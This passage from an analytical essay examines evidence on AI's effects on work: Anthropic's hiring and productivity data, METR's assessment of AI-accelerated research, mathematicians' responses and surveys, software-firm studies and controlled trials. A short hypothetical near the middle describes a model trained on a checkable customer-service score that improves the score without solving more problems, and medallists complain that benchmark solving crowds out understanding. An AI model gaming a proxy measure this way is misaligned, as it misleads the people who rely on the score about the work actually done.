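Output rose: engineers saved 5.1 times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025, and sales staff closed more deals each. To separate the effect of AI from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who had not. They measured each engineer's output against her own earlier output and against that of the others in the same months. Engineers added much more code after they took up agents, and coworkers did not delete or reverse the agents' code more often than code that people wrote. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between engineers, such as talent, but not for differences in timing, because engineers chose when to start. Someone who takes up agents at the start of a big project, for example, would have written more code that month anyway.

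The report's hiring figures are more direct evidence about displacement. Since early 2025, junior employees have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In April 2026, about a third of managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of managers of software teams said they had cut hiring because of AI.

But Anthropic also tripled in size, and it still employs more technical staff than before, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes. If its technical departments had grown from 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of juniors would have doubled from 210 to 420. Had their share stayed at 21%, there would have been 630. More experienced people would hold the other 210 posts. Junior applicants have lost openings, and AI may well be the cause, but the company as a whole has not lost jobs.

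Few employers triple in size while they adopt AI, as Anthropic did. Demand grew so fast that the company hired more people despite the hours it saved. An insurer with the same tools and a steady number of customers has less reason to hire, and could cut staff where Anthropic only changed its mix of staff. Anthropic's experience may therefore overstate how quickly AI will spread and understate how many jobs it will remove where it is adopted.

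### Objections to treating Anthropic as a preview

In the 2025 study, Anthropic's engineers said they gave AI tasks whose results they could check quickly, and mostly kept design and strategy for themselves. A social worker can't check a decision about a family that quickly.

Anthropic's hiring offers some evidence for this objection. In the non-technical departments, juniors made up about 26% of new hires and 25% of staff, with little change over the period. Staff there work for the same company and are just as enthusiastic about AI, so the difference from the technical departments probably lies in the work. But a stable share doesn't prove that AI had no effect on the number of posts.

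The division of work between people and AI is shifting. Between early and mid-2025, the share of Claude Code use that went to design and planning rose from 1% to 10%, and the share for building new features from 14% to 37%. People still spend time checking the results. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees now spend 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

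Anthropic's staff work for the company that makes the models, and they get new ones early. Another company has to buy the same hours of agent work, fit the agents into its own systems and decide who is liable for mistakes. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* rejects the comparison between AI and Covid for this reason, arguing that Covid spread regardless of institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and legal liability.

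The delays these obstacles cause may be temporary, and companies don't always adopt AI more slowly than people expect. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares how much AI American businesses said they would use between 2023 and 2026 with how much they did use. Adoption was slower than they expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their expectations. Businesses have therefore become reasonable judges of their own AI use in the near future, and their expectations are a better guide to the speed of adoption than Anthropic's experience is.

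People who think AI is overrated seldom apply to work at Anthropic, which partly explains why 91% of staff expect a Nobel-level discovery. Staff and the public give similar answers about what AI can do now, so the staff don't seem to exaggerate everything. But enthusiasm has more room to affect their predictions about 2030, because nobody can test those yet, while staff can test their beliefs about today's models every day.

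In 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had raised their productivity by 50%. When the engineering department adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes per engineer per day rose by 67%. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the gain was real, although more code changes do not necessarily produce more value.

Shumer and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in AI, since Shumer runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant and Anthropic sells the agents whose output it describes. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares when it published the two reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) recounts a *Guardian* article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the employment report and its framing. Anthropic published no raw data with that report, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

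A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not evidence that it is false. The direction of any bias depends on the claim. A company that sells AI benefits if customers believe AI saves a lot of time, but the benefit is less clear if voters believe AI causes unemployment. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept Shumer's claim that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but call most of his other conclusions irresponsible.

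### METR's assessment from inside the company

METR came closest to providing an outside check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

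METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

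METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the objection about work that is easy to check also applies to the assessment.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very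 uncertain how to combine it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

Cotra also compares the result with informal reports from the staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x, six times the acceleration that METR estimated for the company's models. Both figures could be right, because research needs more than researchers' labour.

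Suppose that half of earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement, and Cotra settles on about ten times the labour.

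That is close to the staff's own figure, but the match depends heavily on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If labour mattered three times as much as experiments, tripling progress on algorithms would take only about 4.3 times the labour. A 12x uplift would then imply that the company's models were improving nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's range.

The same arithmetic applies to jobs outside research. A worker can truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up while her employer's output only doubles, because the other things it needs have not sped up with her. The employer can cut staff in proportion to her speed-up only if it is willing to produce no more than before. Anthropic wanted more research, and it kept hiring technical staff while its models improved.

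## Mathematics: prize-winners and early-career researchers

Anthropic's engineers describe AI from inside a company that is still adding technical staff. In academic mathematics, permanent posts are scarce, and those who speak about AI include winners of the field's highest prize, tenured professors, and doctoral students who don't know whether they will find a job. They all discuss the same AI systems, so mathematics is a good place to see how much people's professional positions affect what they report.

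In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about arrangements of dots on an infinite sheet of paper. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted the result into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, and that OpenAI then announced solutions to ten major open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks and proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also settled the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) describes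 the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

### What the prize-winners objected to

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people did within a week.

The signatories accept that AI can now solve important open problems. They object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, an argument that 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026) sets out at length. Mathematicians value a solution mainly for the methods and concepts that usually come with it, which others then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to undergraduates. Solving problems is a measurable proxy for understanding, and a company that pursues it at speed can collect answers without those methods and concepts.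 The Riemann proof partly fits this worry. When DeepTech reported on it, Lean had confirmed the logic but people did not yet understand how the proof works, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere had started writing a guide for human readers.

Few people are better placed than Fields medallists to judge whether a result is deep. They are less well placed to judge how many jobs there will be, because most of them would keep their own posts if universities stopped hiring tomorrow. They do care about newcomers. They call students and ideas the profession's most valuable resources, and Tao had raised the threat to skilled people's livelihoods six months earlier, in Klowden and Tao (2026), *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. But worrying about how students will learn to do research is different from estimating how many posts will exist for them.

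### Professors who report gains, and professors who are alarmed

Not all senior mathematicians support the declaration. Tim Gowers, who also holds the medal, published his reasons for not signing. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen points out that human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, can also be too long for any one person to absorb. DeepTech quotes Shing-Tung Yau, another medallist, calling the Riemann proof a good omen.

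Some professors report large gains from AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a senior mathematician calls it "a fantastic tool" and lists new theorems, software, teaching notes and proofread exams among its uses, but limits that verdict to "this stage in my career". The limit matters because a tool that helps a tenured professor prove more theorems also increases the competition students face.

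Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT combine both reactions in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They write that AI can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They expect the profession to survive by valuing judgement, explanation and teaching over being first to prove a theorem, and they want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. The new criteria would affect who is hired without changing the number of posts.

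Senior mathematicians are not uniformly more cheerful than junior ones. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia over the summer, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised that many were optimistic. In November the German Mathematical Society called for better conditions for young researchers, who are under the most pressure from how universities assess them.

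Leading experts can also misjudge how fast their own subject is changing. DeepTech reports that about a month before the Riemann proof, Tao publicly guessed that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050. This is a single guess, reported second-hand, but it underestimated the speed of progress. A forecaster who assumed that leading experts always exaggerate what AI can do would also have expected the proof too late.

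### A letter to the department that reached 60 institutions

Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in late October. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department to gather opinions for a letter about the problems AI was causing. Others passed it on, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States, answered anonymously.

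Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* give the main results:

| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | Fell: 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Getting a tenured post | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
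| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

Brandenberger and colleagues say that participation was voluntary and that the sample does not represent all mathematicians. People who are worried about AI are more likely to fill in such a form and to send it to friends who share the worry, so 70% may well be too high. But if equal numbers of early-career mathematicians had seen their chances rise and fall, the pessimists would have to have been nearly eight times as likely as the optimists to answer. That is possible, but the difference would be very large, so the direction of the result is probably right. The survey was also unlikely to reach people who had already left mathematics, such as a student who left for a job at a bank in August.

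The timing probably makes the answers too mild. Almost all of them came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and all predate the Riemann proof. Romero adds that feelings were changing from week to week and that students may regain some optimism once things settle, so a repeat survey could find more optimism or less.

### What a fall in someone's chances says about jobs

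The headline question measures whether students think their chance of staying has risen or fallen, but not by how much. Suppose 100 students each had a 50% chance of staying, and 70 of them now think it is lower. If each of the 70 lost five percentage points, the expected number who stay would drop from 50 to between 46 and 47. If each lost 40 points, it would drop to 22. The survey result would be 70% in both cases. In response to another question, 81% said they had considered changing their plans because of AI but only 8% had decided to, which suggests that many had not yet made up their minds.

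A student's chance of staying can also fall because she no longer wants to stay. If 100 candidates compete for 20 posts and 30 of them lose motivation and leave, universities still fill all 20 posts, and the remaining candidates' chances rise from 20% to nearly 29%. If nobody leaves but universities cut the 20 posts to 14, the chances fall to 14%. Only the cut is displacement, because it removes six openings. With 77% of respondents less motivated than before, some of the reported fall surely comes from lost motivation, although losing a vocation harms the person even when no job disappears.

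The 76% who expect tenure to become harder to get address displacement more directly, but they are predicting, not describing what has happened to them. One respondent compared the cost of a postdoc, about $40,000 a year, with $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and asked which a university administrator would prefer. The comparison is a good account of how p could become large, with saved hours leading to fewer posts. But it is a student's guess about what administrators would do, and the survey didn't ask any administrators.

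Universities also employ mathematicians to teach. If research takes half of a professor's time and AI does all of it, the department still needs the same number of teaching hours, and can cut staff only by making the remaining professors teach more. DeepTech expects the demand for teaching to protect young mathematicians for a few years. Postdocs have less protection because universities hire them mainly for research, so a professor and a postdoc can hold opposite views about automation risk and both be right about their own jobs.

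AI is also not the only reason to expect fewer openings. Cuts to graduate programmes left the United States with about 200 fewer mathematics PhDs in a single year, according to Boston Review. Academic careers were rare long before 2026. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that under 1% of mathematics undergraduates spend their whole career in academia.

### Who sees the work and who sees the posts

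Many senior mathematicians have tried to reassure younger colleagues with the idea of "proof digestion", in which AI would find the proofs and people would turn them into readable surveys, new concepts and textbooks. When Brandenberger and colleagues asked about this future, more than half of respondents said they would rather leave than do only digestion. Some called it a comfortable story for professors with permanent posts and for technology companies, and asked which funder would pay large numbers of young people to do it for years.

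The Waterloo guide to the Riemann proof suggests the professors are right that the work exists. The students ask whether anyone will pay for it, and there is little evidence on this so far. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics, started a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepTech quotes a comment on Tao's blog that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it would go to checking AI results and to learning tools.

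Professors have one advantage in judging the supply of posts, because they sit on hiring committees and apply for the grants that pay postdocs. Students see job advertisements and rejections, and they know which of their friends are giving up. Neither group has published a count. Comparing the number of posts universities advertised in autumn 2026 with earlier years would give better evidence than any of these accounts, much as payroll records give better evidence about young workers in other occupations.

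Senior mathematicians may also hear less from students than they suppose. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged tenured colleagues in particular to read an anonymous PhD student's post, saying that many students think the same way. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), Hagen asked mathematicians about their place in the profession and the economy as well as their views on AI, to show how material circumstances shape those views. Hagen does not present it as a rigorous survey, and the answers are public, which may discourage job applicants from being frank.

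### Whether other work is like proving theorems

Academic mathematics employs so few people that even a severe loss of jobs there would hardly change a national forecast. It matters to forecasters mainly because it may show what AI will do to other skilled work. Whether it does depends on why AI became so good at mathematics.

One explanation is that a computer can check a proof. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to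 AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Results from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, one from real work at OpenAI and Google and the other from benchmark scores. The benchmark-based figures were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. So if benchmarks suggest that a model can handle a 33-hour task, OpenAI's own staff could rely on it for tasks of about one hour. Much of the work at these companies is code that a computer can test, so the gap may be wider in a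 hospital or a law firm.

However, this evidence goes out of date quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and the line between verifiable and open-ended work can move. Programmers write automatic tests so that a computer can judge their code, and employers in other fields could do something similar. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools with built-in checks of formal reasoning. Taylor, who runs an AI company, is writing about safety rather than jobs, but such tools would also let AI developers train and test models on more of the work that people now judge themselves.

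Suppose a call centre scores each AI reply by whether the customer rings again within a week. This makes the replies checkable, so a developer can train a model to do well on the score. But a customer may not ring back because she has given up, so the score could improve without the model solving more problems. The Fields medallists make the same complaint about their own field, where they say the checkable part of the work has crowded out the part they value. *Math after AI* (2026) says mathematicians prized open problems partly because solving one was the easiest way to verify that work was new and interesting.

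People can lose their jobs to AI that does the work badly if it scores well on a poor measure of that work. An employer who is satisfied with the measure has no reason to keep paying for what it misses. Universities have relied on such a measure. DeepTech quotes the mathematician Moritz Kaßmann as saying that until the end of August they still based appointments and promotions mainly on who had proved a theorem first. A student whose career depended on that measure had good reason to think her chances had fallen, whether or not AI understands mathematics.

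## Software firms: from faster coding to output and jobs

Software firms record every change to their code, so when a programmer truthfully reports that AI has made her faster, researchers can trace the extra code through review and release and then see whether firms employ fewer people. Three teams examined parts of this process in 2026. One studied 718 firms, another a single firm that had ordered its developers to double their output, and the third more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

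### How a threefold speed-up saves a quarter of the time

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours of work, with 40 spent writing code, 20 checking colleagues' code, and 40 on other work such as deciding what to build, meetings and getting the product to customers. If AI makes coding three times faster, coding takes about 13 hours and the whole project about 73. In the formula for displaced jobs, a is 0.4 and s is two-thirds, so the saving is about 27%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 hours.

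The saving also depends on what happens to review:

| What AI does | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | – |
| Coding three times faster | 13 | 20 | 40 | 73 | 27% |
| Review three times faster too | 13 | 7 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Review takes half as long again | 13 | 30 | 40 | 83 | 17% |
| Review takes twice as long | 13 | 40 | 40 | 93 | 7% |

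In the last row, the extra 20 hours of review cancel three-quarters of the saving. The programmer would not mention these hours, because a colleague works them. The formula also omits them, since s covers only the hours in which people use AI, so a forecaster has to subtract them separately.

An employer with 100 people on such projects could make the same amount of software with 73 of them. It could also keep all 100 and make 36% more, but only if the programmers with spare time can take on other work. If none can, slow review limits the firm's output without protecting programmers' jobs, because 13 programmers can write all the code the 20 reviewers have time to check and the other 27 have nothing to do.

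### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who started using a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because developers in the same year who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

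Developers using AI that completes lines of code as they type saved about 40% more code changes. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) rose by 30%. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work on their own, because they can't publish releases themselves, so the fair comparison is with the 140% increase in code changes, which is still much larger.

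Even the 140% figure is a poor guide to paid programming. It averages each person's percentage gain, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as a professional. Agents working alongside the developer raised the number of changes by 217% among the least active quarter, who had averaged fewer than one a week, and by 62% among the most active. If a hobbyist goes from one change a week to three and a professional goes from 50 to 60, the average gain is 110%, but the total rises by only 24%. The data also exclude private code, which is most of what companies write for themselves.

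People may also try new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look useful. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a popular tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker saved 23% more changes in the long run, so busy periods could account for some of the AI gain but not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines material from the stage before with human effort. If the material increases by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the stage's output increases by a factor G:

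G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the material it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more material can make up for a shortage of effort. The values that best fit the data on line completion are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, tripling the lines of code produces 53% more finished files, and an unlimited supply of code would produce only 59% more. Five such stages lie between a line of code and a release, and after all five, tripling the code yields about 9% more releases. To keep things simple, the model holds human effort fixed at the later stages, whereas a real developer could use the hours she saves to do more review.

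Companies show a similar gap. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events, from saved code to calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks and legal approval take, which should have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

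After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the product. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that firms were finishing larger tasks instead. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

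These are averages for whole firms, including staff who rarely use the tools, so heavy users probably gained more than 30%. The firms are unusual because they pay to measure their engineers' work, and they may be better than most at turning extra code into products. If so, the gains would shrink even more at other firms. Jellyfish suggests other reasons for the gap in its commentary on an early version of the study. Developers may spend the time they save on testing or repairing old code, and firms may be using AI mainly for low-risk work. In both cases, AI saves time that doesn't appear as new features.

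### A firm where almost everyone used AI

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

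To estimate how much of that came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users saw no gain. Early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their coworkers even before they had AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect.

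He and colleagues say their results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average, because conditions at the company were unusually good. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, encouraged staff to experiment and had many new projects. Developers gained 44% on newer code and 12% on older code, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. A bank with decades-old systems and a fixed budget should expect smaller gains.

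The upper bound applies to other firms, not to AI's effect at this one. Output also rose among developers who weren't using AI, and AI may have caused part of that rise, for example through the automated reviewers that checked everyone's code. He and his colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

He and colleagues were also running out of developers without AI to compare with, which made their estimates less precise. Their main sample had 451 developers who used AI and 113 who, according to the usage logs, never did. But about a third of those 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, so some of them had used AI. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. When He and colleagues compared new users only with people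 who had not yet started, the average gain fell from 42% to between 14% and 18%, and it was no longer clearly different from zero. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, but the drop also shows how much the estimate depends on a small group of holdouts. METR had a related problem, because it lost the developers who would not work without AI.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase in pull requests didn't come simply from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. But He and colleagues had no data on what the code achieved, so they couldn't tell whether customers got twice as much useful software.

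The company's pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person checked fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

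### What the studies found about employment

Demirer and colleagues have no data on employment, and He and colleagues did not study it. If the company's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and pull requests per developer by a factor of 2.09, about one and a half times as many people were submitting code. Some of them were probably managers who had taken up coding again with AI, so this doesn't show that the company hired more engineers.

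Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff and of more than 13.8% in its engineers. Suppose agents let a firm do the same engineering with 10% fewer engineers, and the firm cuts all of those jobs (p = 1). If engineers are a quarter of its staff, total employment falls by 2.5%. Chen and Stratton's data can't exclude either fall, so their result is compatible both with no job losses and with employers turning all the time saved into job cuts.

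Employment can also hold steady for a while after hiring has slowed. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 firms that employ 38% of American programmers. These firms review their GitHub contracts on fixed dates, set before GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. A review made it easier to buy Copilot, and a year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have it than firms still waiting for one. The dates should have little to do with how well a firm is doing, so Raymond and Dillon could separate Copilot's effect from the firm's own growth.

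Among firms that bought Copilot because their review came due, hiring of technical staff fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms did not lay off more people, and their technical workforce did not measurably shrink in the first year. But if an average firm, with about 1,000 technical staff, hired 16 fewer people every quarter and as many people left as before, its technical workforce would be about 6% smaller within a year than otherwise. Chen and Stratton's test for engineers could miss a fall of that size.

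Raymond and Dillon also show how badly a simple comparison of adopters with other firms can mislead. Since the end of 2022, adopters' technical hiring has fallen by 10% relative to other firms, which suggests that AI destroys jobs, but their technical workforce has grown by nearly 7%, which suggests the opposite. Both results arise largely because adopters hired unusually heavily in 2021, before companies could buy Copilot. The 29% figure avoids this problem, but it describes only firms that bought Copilot when it was convenient, leaving out enthusiasts who would have bought it anyway and firms that never did. It also covers only the period up to mid-2025, before most firms had agents.

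Fewer openings at these firms does not necessarily mean fewer programming jobs overall, since rejected applicants may find work at smaller companies. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports that the number of American software developers has reached a record after three years of AI use. AI as Normal Technology describes a study by Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that this number is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They could not count people who became self-employed, so the true slowdown may be smaller. Employment can be at a record and still be lower than it would have been without AI, for example if 100 jobs became 102 instead of 105. Firm-level hiring and national employment both point to AI reducing openings for programmers while total employment still rises, and neither supports a forecast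 of mass layoffs so far.

### Whether the bottleneck will last

The gap between code and finished software may keep protecting jobs if people still have to review what AI writes, or it may close once AI can do the review. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas treats the gap as temporary and expects reorganisation, training and better tools to reveal the gains "sooner than later". Demirer and colleagues also think the gap may narrow, because each generation of tools has taken over later stages of the work.

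Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports the idea of a delay, at least for review, since AI took over much of that work in under a year. But people remained a constraint. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from a first human review to approval, and the company kept up partly by sending a smaller share of changes through careful human review.

In the invented project, if AI does all the review as well as tripling the speed of coding, the total falls to 53 hours, a saving of 47%. Most of the remaining time goes to deciding what to build and finding people who want it, and there is some evidence that these tasks already hold software back. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than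 ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give them.

Either explanation weakens the hope that cheaper software will create enough demand to keep every programmer busy. But app stores are a small part of the market, and a hospital or bank may want years' worth of software that it has never been able to afford.

So far the code review bottleneck has protected experienced engineers, who do the reviewing, better than the juniors who used to write most of the code. If AI takes over review, experienced engineers lose that protection. The company in He and colleagues' study has already automated much of its review, so its payroll over the next few years would be a good test of whether this happens.

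## Controlled trials of chatbots and the Danish workforce

Few employers outside software record their work in enough detail to show where saved time goes, so forecasters often base their estimates of the gain from AI on controlled trials. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, combined trial results with an estimate of how quickly companies would adopt AI, and predicted that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years.

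The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard is a check on such forecasts. It covers the occupations in several of the best-known trials and compares what workers report about AI with official records of their pay and hours. The workers reported far smaller gains than the trials found, and selection explains part of the difference.

### The trials that forecasters cite most

Four early studies supply most of the figures. Far stronger models have since replaced the AI they tested, so their percentages are now history.

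Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company while it introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The company did this in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more customer issues per hour. According to Imas, less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes gave slightly worse answers.

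Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals with degrees a writing task from their line of work, such as a press release, and let some of them, chosen at random, use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 37% less time, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their work more highly. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, describes how the participants spent their time. Those with ChatGPT took 17 minutes, ten fewer than those without it. They spent about three minutes before pasting in a large block of text and another 14 editing it.

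Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. Consultants in the bottom half by ability improved by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

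Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed large company. Developers who used GitHub's Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. Their attempts to build working software from their code rose by 38%, but the share that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been guesswork. The 26% estimate is for developers who used Copilot, and the average gain across everyone offered it was smaller. If 60% took up the offer, for example, the average gain would be about 16%.

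### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since run trials with newer AI, including METR's trials with open-source developers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives more help to people with less education. Most trials take place inside one firm or occupation, where everyone has passed the same hiring process. A trial at a company that employs only graduates can't show what AI does for people without degrees.

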